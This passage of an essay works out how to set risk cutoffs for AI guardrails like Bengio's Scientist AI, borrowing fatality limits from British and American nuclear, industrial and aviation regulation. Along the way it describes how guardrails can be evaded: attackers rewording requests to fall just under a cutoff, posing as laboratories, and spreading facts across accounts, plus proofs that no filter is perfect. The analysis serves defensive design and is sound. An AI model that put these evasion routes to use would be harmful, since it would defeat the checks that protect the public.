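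To check it, the designer would have to show how the increases from single answers combine. For a deployment of limited length, the designer could then treat A_safe as a risk budget and divide it among the answers. The paper mentions a fixed α, a running total, a total that resets after each episode and an α that changes over time, but leaves the choice to future work. Resetting the total after each conversation would be simple, but on its own would not limit the combined risk from a year's conversations.

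Suppose an attack needs facts A and B, each useless alone. Releasing A adds little risk if the system is likely to withhold B. If the user then asks for B, a guardrail that takes the earlier answer into account will estimate a large increase in risk and withhold it, but one that judges each question in isolation may release both facts. The 2026 rule treats the history of earlier questions as an optional input, and even a full history of one account would omit questions the same user asked from a second account.

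The paper's main theorem also uses A_safe to define a dangerous predictor, which is one that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe if deployed behind the guardrail. The theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

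Nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Lowering A_safe also makes more predictors count as dangerous, so the theorem may give less assurance that training has avoided them. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't try to resolve it.

Both limits rest on the assumption that withholding is safe, which is plausible for a chatbot that leaves a question unanswered. For a system that controls a machine, doing nothing may be dangerous, and the paper says such a system needs a conservative fallback action.

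For the public-health laboratory, the result depends on the definition of the harm event. If the event includes any outbreak that kills 1,000 people, not only deliberate attacks, the virus answer may lower the event's log-odds by helping to stop a natural outbreak, and so it may pass.

### When the harm estimates are wrong

Critics can object that neither limit is much use if the harm estimates are wrong. In the 2026 paper, even the definition of a dangerous predictor depends on estimates, because Bengio and colleagues judge a deployment by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the training data, which may differ from the true ones. If nothing in the data suggests that a compound is poisonous, the ideal estimate is low, the guardrail releases the recipe and the deployment still counts as safe. They acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the data reveal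 the relevant hazards.

A real system will only approximate the ideal reasoner, so the paper proposes a safety margin. If an estimate may be off by 0.001, the designer subtracts 0.001 from the cutoff. This works for a cutoff of 5%, but a cutoff of one in a million would become negative, and the guardrail would withhold every answer. The margin helps with tiny cutoffs only if the error is even smaller, and the paper leaves measuring that error to future work.

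Bengio and colleagues also argue that, with more training, confident mistakes become rare among the questions people ask. But attackers will look for the questions where mistakes remain, and the 2026 proof does not cover questions designed to fool the system. The Bayesian oracle paper leaves open how to stop an AI agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator.

### Proofs that no filter is perfect

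In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that filters have limits even when their designers make no mistakes. Their proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. For some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their result for filtering answers is stronger. For every model, there could be another whose harmful answers look just like the first model's ordinary answers, even to a filter with more computing power than the model.

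Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. They argue that if one such system proposed experiments and a more powerful one checked them, the checker could still miss some dangers. They also question why Scientist AI would need a second AI as a filter if it is as trustworthy as its designers hope. One reason is misuse, since a perfectly honest predictor would still give an attacker correct instructions.

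The paper acknowledges that the model constructed to prove its main theorem may behave in contrived ways. The theorems show that such models can exist, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one. Unlike the result about answers, the result about prompts also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model, which would not be true if one network both answered the question and estimated the harm.

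A calibrated guardrail gives answers that look alike the same estimate, which is their average risk, so a probability cutoff either withholds all of them or releases all of them. If one in 10,000 of these answers leads to the harm event, a cutoff of one in 100,000 withholds the whole group, and a cutoff of one in 1,000 releases it. When the average risk is above the cutoff, the guardrail can still keep the risk per answer below it, but only by refusing the whole group.

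The theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* rules out less than the paper's title suggests. If a model's answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect guard exists, although the theorem gives no general way to build it. For any pattern of use, there is also a guard that blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired.

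Attacks can cause large expected losses even when the average error rate is low. If one use in a million is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success causes at least $10 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. The paper recommends that a rule state the error rate it tolerates, under what pattern of use and against which attackers. A cutoff gives the tolerated risk per answer but doesn't specify the pattern of use or the attackers.

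Developers can also add other protections. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI guardrail as one of several overlapping safeguards, alongside independent verification and operational controls. Extra safeguards help most when they miss different harmful answers. Two filters that each miss one harmful answer in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same ones. Filters that use the same predictor or training data are likely to share many mistakes.

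## Fatality limits in nuclear power, aviation and industry

The papers on Scientist AI explain how to apply a limit but give no number. Safety regulators in other industries have published such numbers for decades, along with some of their reasons.

### Britain's three bands of risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, decides how much risk is too much. HSE divides risks into three bands. It rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. People put up with tolerable risks in return for a benefit such as a job or electricity, on the understanding that the risks are kept as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that HSE doesn't usually press for further precautions.

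HSE gives figures for the boundaries between the bands in terms of individual risk of death, the yearly probability that a hazard kills one particular exposed person. A risk is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". For both groups, it is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. HSE describes these figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

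The upper limits came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the first version appeared in 1988. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that people in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced. HSE then judged that the limit for the public should be ten times lower.

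Few industries come near these limits. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. Gas killed about one in 1.5 million people in Britain each year in the late 1990s, a rate within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped gas safety checks, because they put their tenants at greater risk than the average.

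HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most housing developments where the individual risk is above ten in a million a year, raises no safety objection below one in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. It is stricter because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making existing sites safer. The same reasoning supports a lower guardrail cutoff for questions where a refusal does the user little harm.

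### Why meeting a limit is not enough

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The nuclear industry calls this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", as the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* explains. The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can decline a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

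Suppose a safety device would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, preventing an average of 0.01 deaths a year. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth about £10,000 a year. An employer could refuse a device that cost slightly more than that under an ordinary cost-benefit test, but not under the gross disproportion test.

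HSE sets no fixed multiple for "gross". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review for the UK government, reports that the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of ten at the upper limit, falling to one at the lower target. With a factor of ten, the employer would have to buy the device unless it cost more than £100,000 a year. In the cost formula for a guardrail, the same factor would multiply L, the loss from a missed hazard, by ten and so divide the cutoff by about ten.

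The ALARP duty is law, whereas the three bands are regulators' policy. An employer whose workers face a yearly risk of one in two million must therefore still take any further reasonably practicable precaution, even though an inspector would be unlikely to pursue the matter. HSE also expects employers to follow established good practice whatever the risk estimate. For example, if good practice requires a machine guard, it must stay on however briefly the machine runs.

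If the ALARP duty applied to AI, a developer would have to adopt any reasonably practicable improvement that caught more hazards, such as a better harm estimator, even if every released answer already fell below the cutoff.

The meaning of gross disproportion is in dispute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites a 2011 case in which the UK's highest court examined the test and one of the judges, Lord Mance, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that some people consider this remark binding and others do not. It recommended a test of simple proportionality, which would also consider whether a precaution might stop a desirable activity. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) instead proposed defining "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026.

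### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared nuclear risks with the risks people already face. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it arrived at two numerical goals in 1986:

- For an average person within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
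- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the first goal would allow a risk of one in two million. The NRC argued that 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. The NRC also said that exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily be a significant additional risk, so the figure was a cautious judgement about what counts as small.

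The NRC also proposed a guideline that the frequency of a large release of radioactive material from a reactor should be less than one in a million per year of operation. A hundred reactors that only just met this guideline would together have about a one-in-10,000 chance of a large release each year.

Reactor accident probabilities are too low to check by observation, so analysts estimate them using probabilistic risk assessment. They identify the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of the steps. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety warned of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cites two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and operator. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts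 Bar as at Sequoyah, but after recalculation it was only twice as likely.

The NRC accordingly kept its goals separate from its binding rules. Plants had to comply with the ordinary regulations, and the goals could be only one factor in a licensing decision. But the NRC did use the goals in developing its guidelines on when to require safety improvements at existing plants.

### Aviation's one in a billion

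US guidance from 1988, which Koessler and colleagues cite, limits the probability of aircraft failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Passengers and crew bear most of this risk.

One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so test flights can't show that a design meets the limit. Engineers can instead combine the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has three independent control systems, needs only one of them, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. That chance could be far higher if the systems share a power supply.

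The total risk also depends on how many kinds of failure the engineers count. If an aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 different ways, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour, the combined probability would be about one in ten million.

The limits in the table use different units, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

| Limit | Unit | Who bears the risk | Evidence of compliance |
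|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, unacceptable for workers: above 1 in 1,000 | One worker, per year | Workers | Death records and risk assessments |
| HSE, unacceptable for the public: above 1 in 10,000 | One member of the public, per year | People exposed to the hazard | Death records and risk assessments |
| HSE, broadly acceptable: below one in a million | One person, per year | Workers and the public | Death records and risk assessments |
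| NRC, health goals: 0.1% of comparable risks | Average risk to people near a plant | People within one mile (accidents) or ten miles (cancer) | Calculated accident risks and expected radiation doses |
| NRC, large release: below one in a million | One reactor, per year | People in the path of the release | Calculated accident probabilities |
| Aviation: one in a billion | One flight-hour | Mostly passengers and crew | Calculations from the failure rates of parts |

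### Where one in a million came from

In nuclear regulation, the one-in-a-million figure goes back at least to 1973. That year, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. They defined a serious accident as one that exposed people to more radiation than the rules on reactor sites allowed. In 1976, the advisory committee proposed the same frequency for a much worse event, one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. HSE later applied one in a million to an individual's yearly risk of death rather than to the frequency of accidents.

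Other proposals from the period varied widely. In 1981, the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, suggested a limit on individual risk of one in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper limit of one in 10,000 and a design target of one in 100 million.

HSE defends the one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's annual risk of death is about one in 100, so an extra one in a million makes very little difference. People also accept risks of this size or larger when they fly or use gas and electricity. HSE adds that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, for example by powering life-support machines.

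These comparisons show that one in a million is a small risk, but they would support a limit of two in a million almost as well. How small it looks also depends on a person's existing risk of death. According to HSE's figures, about one in 8,700 girls aged 5 to 14 died in 1999. An extra risk of one in a million would raise their yearly risk of death by nearly 1%, compared with about 0.01% for the population as a whole.

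Britain's nuclear regulator turned a fatality risk of one in a million into an engineering target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, the calculation assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert, however small the dose. People in Britain receive an average of 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

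The Taskforce considers the target far too strict. Inspectors are meant to use it only to decide when further questions are no longer worth their time, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treat it as a goal to reach. The regulator also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. In one reactor design, engineers added expensive air filters that reduced the dose from emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

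The UK government agreed that the dose target was overly conservative and asked an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply the three bands. The government did not change the bands or the radiation model. A cutoff for AI could become overly conservative in the same way if developers tightened it whenever their systems improved, without checking whether the extra false refusals prevented any harm.

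### How AI misuse differs

A construction firm can compare its risk limit with the number of workers who die each year, but AI developers have no comparable count of deaths from misuse. Nuclear power is a closer parallel because severe accidents are rare there too. But nuclear engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, while no one has a similar record for the steps between an AI's answer and an attack.

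Attackers make the problem harder. The NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its 1983 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, but deliberate acts are the main concern with AI misuse. Past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones because an attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or try another system, whereas fitting a stronger valve does not make the pump next to it more likely to fail.

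The number of people exposed is also much larger. The NRC's numerical goals cover people within ten miles of a plant, but a virus made with an AI's help could reach almost anyone. If all eight billion people faced a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000, about 8,000 would die each year. HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, would allow 800,000 deaths a year.

HSE recognises that a low risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total, and it has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. But it warns that this limit was designed for major industrial sites and may not suit burst dams or crowd crushes. AI misuse differs even more from accidents at such sites, so the limit may not suit it either.

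ALARP also leaves out most of the harm from false refusals. It weighs the risk against the employer's own costs, but when a guardrail withholds a harmless answer, the user bears most of the loss. HSE would not expect a railway company to consider whether higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous than trains, although it says the government could properly consider this. Under the same approach, an AI developer could ignore the harm a refusal does to the public-health laboratory. The Taskforce's proposal to count the loss of desirable activities would help correct this.

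### The case for borrowing the limits

One argument for borrowing these limits is consistency. If a chemical company may not expose its neighbours to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, an AI company should have to explain why it may impose a higher one. An outside figure would also make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient limit for fear of losing customers. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance helps prevent this kind of motivated reasoning and makes companies more likely to act on their risk estimates.

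Another argument concerns public legitimacy. Layfield held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. The NRC invited public comments on its proposed goals and held two workshops on them with people from industry, public-interest groups and universities. It then spent two years evaluating a revised version, partly by comparing it with earlier regulatory decisions. The goals generally agreed with those decisions, although the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

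These discussions were about nuclear power, so they don't show that the public would accept the same risks from AI. But a regulator could copy the procedure by publishing a provisional cutoff, applying it to a sample of past requests and revising it based on the missed hazards and false refusals.

Koessler and colleagues looked at how other industries use risk limits and concluded that AI companies should start experimenting with them. Their main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A limit could also encourage companies to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set the capability thresholds that most developers already use. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

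Koessler and colleagues think a risk limit should inform a decision but not determine it. In the Scientist AI guardrail, the cutoff alone decides each case. They were writing about a few major decisions, such as whether to release a model, which managers have time to discuss. A guardrail may handle millions of questions a day and needs an automatic rule. Their advice is easier to follow when people choose that rule, because they can weigh a fatality limit from another industry alongside the quality of the harm estimates and the harm caused by false refusals. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define the limits, but they encourage companies to start defining them without waiting for regulators.

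## From a yearly fatality limit to a cutoff for each answer

A fatality limit covers one person for one year, but a guardrail needs a limit for one answer. To convert one to the other, a designer can calculate how many deaths a year the limit allows and divide them among the answers the system gives. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly assumptions, and changing one of them can move the cutoff by a factor of 100 or more.

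### The calculation

The starting point here is the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable, one in a million a year.

1. Assume that the limit applies to everyone alive and that everyone is equally exposed. With 8 billion people, it allows 8,000 expected deaths a year.
2. Assume that AI gives 900 billion answers a year and may use up the whole allowance. Each answer can then carry about nine billionths of an expected death.
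3. Assume that one answer in 10,000 touches the hazard and that the rest carry no risk. That leaves 90 million answers to share the 8,000 deaths, or about 0.00009 each.
4. Assume that the harm event kills exactly a million people. An answer carries 0.00009 expected deaths if it adds about nine in 100 billion to the probability of the event, so that is the cutoff.

As a formula:

cutoff = (r × P) / (n × s × N)

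Here r is the yearly limit for one person, P is the number of people exposed, n is the number of answers a year, s is the share of answers that involve the hazard, and N is the number of deaths in the harm event. If the event kills 1,000 people instead of a million, the cutoff rises to about one in 11 million.

For the 1,000-death event and a $10 answer, the cost formula gave a cutoff of one in 1.4 billion, about 125 times stricter than the one from the yearly fatality limit. At $14.2 million per death, 0.00009 expected deaths comes to about $1,300, so the two methods agree only if a sensitive answer is typically worth that much. An answer to the public-health laboratory might be worth that much, but most answers to curious users are not.

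The figure of 900 billion answers a year is based on use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer service up to July 2025. By then, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 940 billion a year, according to a passage from the paper quoted in National Review. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives a daily figure equivalent to a little over 900 billion a year.

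Use has grown since then. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. If each user sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is now about 1.6 trillion a year. It may be higher, because people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). There may also be more answers than messages, since an AI agent may query the predictor many times to carry out one request. Using 1.6 trillion would lower the cutoff by a little under half, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

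### What moves the result

The table changes the assumptions and shows the resulting cutoff for the million-death event.

| Assumption | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| As calculated above | 9 in 100 billion |
| Yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, HSE's upper limit for the public | 9 in a billion |
| One answer in a million touches the hazard | 9 in a billion |
| Every answer touches the hazard | 9 in a quadrillion |
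| AI misuse may use only a tenth of the limit | 9 in a trillion |
| Ten equally busy developers share that tenth | 9 in 10 trillion |

The share of sensitive answers has the widest range, and it depends partly on how the designer draws the boundary. A category that covers all of virology contains far more answers than one that covers only ways to make viruses more contagious. The narrower category gives a higher cutoff, but only if we assume that everything outside it is harmless. If each ordinary answer carried one billionth of an expected death, together they would use up about 900 of the 8,000 deaths.

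AI misuse is also only one of the hazards people face. An individual limit is supposed to cover all of them, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. They are consultants who set targets for chemical plants, where the target for a single accident scenario is usually ten times stricter than the overall limit, on the assumption that a site might have ten such scenarios. They admit that this rule of thumb is very generic. For AI, the scenarios might include attacks on power grids and water supplies as well as pandemics.

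Developers would have to share the allowance too. If ten equally large companies each based its calculation on all 8,000 deaths, together they could impose ten times the intended risk while each reported meeting the limit. A company can't calculate its share without knowing how many sensitive answers the others give, so either the companies have to exchange those figures or a regulator has to assign the shares.

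The calculation also leaves out who asks the questions. Suppose 9 million people ask the 90 million sensitive questions, an average of ten each. The designer could give each person a yearly risk allowance of about nine in 10 billion, enough for ten answers at the cutoff or one answer that is ten times as risky. Somebody who asked 1,000 questions could then add at most a hundredth of the total risk that the fixed cutoff permits. But the guardrail would have to detect repeated questions. If a user asks the same thing in 20 different ways, nearly all the added risk comes from the first answer, so counting the full risk each time would overstate the danger about twentyfold.

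Expected deaths add up the same way whether or not the attacks are connected, but shared errors in the estimates change the total. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a mistake about a whole branch of biology makes all the system's estimates there 1,000 times too low. If the system uses its full allowance in that branch, the expected number of deaths is about 88,000 a year instead of 8,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% case, in which eight attacks a year each kill a million people. Spreading the risk over many answers doesn't help, because the same mistake affects all of them.

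However, the calculation assumes every sensitive answer carries the maximum risk the cutoff allows, when most would carry far less. If 2% of the 90 million carried the maximum risk and the rest carried a thousandth of it, the expected toll would be about 170 deaths. That would leave most of the allowance unused, but raising the cutoff nearly fiftyfold to use the rest would release extra answers that are riskier than any the guardrail released before. Attackers may also reword their requests until the estimated risk drops just below the cutoff, so past traffic doesn't reliably predict how many answers will end up there.

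### A fixed cutoff or a running budget

With a fixed cutoff, the total risk depends on how many sensitive questions people ask. If they ask twice as many as the designer expected, the most the guardrail can allow rises from 8,000 expected deaths to 16,000. A running risk budget avoids this: the guardrail adds up the estimated risk of the answers it has released during the year and stops releasing sensitive answers when the total reaches 8,000 expected deaths.

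Under a budget, the AI can also release valuable answers that a fixed cutoff would block. Suppose the public-health laboratory's answer is worth $50,000 and adds 100 in 100 billion to the probability of the million-death event, while an answer to a curious user is worth $1 and adds five in 100 billion. With a fixed cutoff of nine in 100 billion, the AI withholds the laboratory's answer and releases the curious user's. But the laboratory's answer yields $50 million of benefit per expected death, and the curious user's yields $20,000. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the AI should release the laboratory's answer and withhold the curious user's.

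To get the most benefit within the yearly fatality limit, the designer would rank all the year's answers by benefit per expected death and release them, highest first, until the limit was reached. If every answer were equally beneficial, this would mean ranking them by risk, and a fixed cutoff would work just as well. But the guardrail can't rank questions that nobody has asked yet. It could instead set a minimum benefit per expected death, release only answers that exceeded it, and raise the minimum whenever expected deaths were adding up too fast to stay within the limit.

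This method needs an estimate of each answer's value, and users have more information about that than the guardrail has. An attacker could inflate the estimate by claiming to work for a public-health laboratory. A first-come, first-served budget might run out in October and leave real laboratories without answers until January, and someone could deliberately cause this by flooding the system with risky questions. Keeping a cap on each answer's harm probability as well, perhaps at 100 times the fixed cutoff, would stop one request from using a large part of the budget and limit the damage if the running total were wrong.

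### The same limit in log-odds

The 2026 Scientist AI rule limits the rise in the log-odds of harm instead of the added probability. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework needs no assumption about the background risk, which is the probability of the harm event if the system withholds its answers, but converting a fatality limit into a cutoff does need one. The example here uses an assumed background risk of one in 1,000 a year for a million-death attack by anyone in the world.

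For a small added probability d and a background risk b, the rise in log-odds is about d/(b(1−b)). If the background risk is one in 1,000 and the added probability is nine in 100 billion, α, the limit for one answer, is about 0.00000009. To apply this limit, the guardrail would have to distinguish 0.001 from 0.00100000009. In the 32-bit format that many computer programs use, neighbouring numbers near 0.001 are about 12 in 100 billion apart, so the format can't reliably represent the difference.

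The numbers are easier to work with if the harm event is defined as an attack by this particular user. Suppose the one-in-1,000 risk comes from 10 million people who are equally likely to attack, so each has a background risk of one in 10 billion. The same added probability now raises the log-odds by about 0.64. But a fixed α allows more added risk when the background risk is higher, so the designer would have to set a different α for each user. Setting the cutoff directly on the added probability is simpler.

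For the whole deployment, 8,000 expected deaths a year corresponds to 0.008 attacks that each kill a million people. Adding that to a background risk of 0.001 raises the log-odds of such an attack by about 2.2, so A_safe would be about 2.2. A limit that regulators describe as broadly acceptable would therefore let AI make the attack about nine times as likely. With a background risk of 0.01, A_safe would be about 0.6, and the attack would become about 1.8 times as likely.

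### Two mistakes with individual limits

Stanley and colleagues list mistakes they have seen in real safety assessments. One is dividing an individual limit by the number of people exposed. An engineer who starts with a tolerable risk of one in 100,000 for one person may conclude that the limit for ten people must be one in a million. This is wrong because each person's risk is the same however many others are exposed.

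They relate the two kinds of risk with a formula:

individual risk = (N × F) / P

F is the yearly frequency of an event that kills N of the P people exposed. With an individual limit of one in a million, a population of 8 billion and a million deaths, F is 0.008, or one attack every 125 years. A designer who divided the limit by 8 billion would allow each person a risk of about one in eight quadrillion. That amounts to one expected death worldwide every million years, and it would make the cutoff 8 billion times too strict.

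The formula gives an average, so it can understate the risk to the people in most danger. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. Each technician is more likely to die than each operator, because the site employs only eight technicians and 30 operators. The risk from AI misuse could be just as uneven. If it fell entirely on one region of 80 million people, keeping each person's yearly risk of death within one in a million would allow 80 deaths a year rather than 8,000.

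The other mistake is to confuse individual and societal risk by using the one-in-a-million figure as a limit on how often the million-death attack may happen. That would be 8,000 times stricter than the individual limit requires. A society might well want the stricter limit, but it would need a separate reason, because HSE's comparison with everyday risks to one person doesn't justify it.

The individual limit alone can be far too lenient. It allows 8,000 deaths a year no matter how they occur, so it would allow eight attacks a year that each killed 1,000 people, which hardly anyone would call broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that an attacker acquires a biological weapon. If that means 0.01 percentage points and every such weapon killed a million people, the company would be accepting 100 expected deaths.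 Stanley and colleagues say that a site with major hazards has to meet both an individual and a societal limit, and that the societal limit is usually stricter.

They also warn against stretching simple methods too far. Their paper concerns layer of protection analysis, in which engineers multiply the failure rates of successive safeguards to the nearest factor of ten. They recommend a more sophisticated method for accidents that could kill more than ten people. The conversion above is simpler than layer of protection analysis, and it is applied to an event that kills a million people.

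### Why nobody can check the cutoff by counting

If each answer has a probability p of causing the harm event, the chance of seeing no event in n independent answers is (1−p)ⁿ. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p needs enough answers to bring this chance down to 5%. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p), which is about 3/p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

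For a cutoff of nine in 100 billion, the developer would need about 34 billion sensitive answers without an attack. At 90 million answers a year, that would take about 375 years. If one attack did occur, the developer would need about 53 billion answers (4.7/p, where p is the cutoff).

Testing the more lenient cutoff for 1,000-death attacks would take just 34 million answers, which the system would give in four and a half months. If AI caused no such attack in that time, that would show only that it was causing fewer than eight a year.

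Real conditions are worse than the formula assumes. Developers keep replacing their models, and a new model may make different mistakes. If a model gives 45 million sensitive answers before it is replaced, with no known harm, that record shows only that its rate of harm is below one in 15 million, a bound about 750 times looser than needed. The count would also miss attacks that nobody traces to an answer.

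Bengio and colleagues accept a similar limitation for their safety theorem, which depends on dangerous predictors being rare. Researchers could refute that assumption by training many predictors and finding many dangerous ones, but finding none would not prove it. Proving it requires an argument about how dangerous predictors arise. They sketch one using the example of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to harm 100 users, its guardrail would have to make the same kind of mistake on 100 separate turns with each user. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be one in 10 to the power of 20,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration and do not assume independence. One shared blind spot could produce all 10,000 mistakes.

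### What could replace counting

The alternative to counting attacks is to break an attack into steps and estimate each one. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as laying out the causal path from a hazard to a harm, together with estimating how likely each step is and how much damage follows. Most published attempts to measure AI risk measure only what the model can do. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that analysts can infer little about harm from it until they add the attackers, their targets and the remaining steps.

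Here is an invented model for the virus question:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The person asking intends a mass attack | 1 in 100,000 |
| The answer gets them past a step where they would otherwise have failed | 1 in 100 |
| They complete all the other steps | 1 in 1,000 |
| The attack kills a million people | 1 in 100 |

The product is one in a trillion, well below the cutoff of nine in 100 billion, so the guardrail releases the answer. If the question were so specialised that one in 1,000 askers intended an attack, the product would be one in ten billion, just above the cutoff, and the guardrail would withhold the answer.

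Counting is more practical for single steps. By the rule of three, even the rarest step in the table would take 300,000 observations rather than 34 billion. A laboratory study could give people a harmless substitute for the dangerous task and measure how much an answer helps them. Intent is harder to observe, and nobody can run trials of the last step.

Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If all four figures were three times too low, the true risk would be 81 times the estimate and almost at the cutoff. The steps may also depend on one another. If the same skilled people succeed at several of the hard steps, multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the chance of an attack. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

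Researchers have taken quantitative risk modeling furthest for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each step of an attack with and without help from a language model, the comparison needed to calculate the added probability of harm. It also includes the number of attackers and the number of attempts they make. A guardrail based only on the chance that one attack succeeds would miss the harm from an answer that saves attackers time and lets them try ten times as often. The paper lists helping to set risk thresholds as one use of such models.

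*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the risk without AI and calculates the proportional increase in expected harm when AI is used. It links the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which, and draws random samples from it to get a range of outcomes. The inputs come partly from a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise, and partly from language models simulating experts. A developer who used the model-generated estimates to test a guardrail would need to check whether the guardrail's predictor had the same errors.

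The log-odds rule can use a proportional increase directly. If AI makes a rare event 20% more likely, the log-odds rise by about 0.18. Deriving a cutoff from a fatality limit requires the absolute increase, and therefore also the number of attacks that would happen without AI. Past incidents give some idea of that number for data thefts, but there has been no million-death attack with an engineered virus from which to estimate it.

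Investigators could also count warning signs that are more common than attacks. Suppose a risk model predicts 10,000 attempts to buy a restricted ingredient for every completed attack. A limit of nine in 100 billion on attacks then implies a limit of about nine in ten million on attempted purchases. It would take 3.4 million answers with no attempted purchase to check that limit, and the system would give that many in two weeks. The check depends on the predicted ratio being accurate, and it fails if attackers find a way to do without the ingredient.

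Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees against the worst events. An AI developer could imitate this by forbidding a few kinds of answer whatever their estimated risk, such as complete instructions for making a virus more contagious. The developer would then not need to estimate the probability of an attack, but the guardrail would still have to detect forbidden answers however they were disguised. Touzet and colleagues think the opacity of current AI hinders strong guarantees, and they call for research into systems that engineers can prove are safe.

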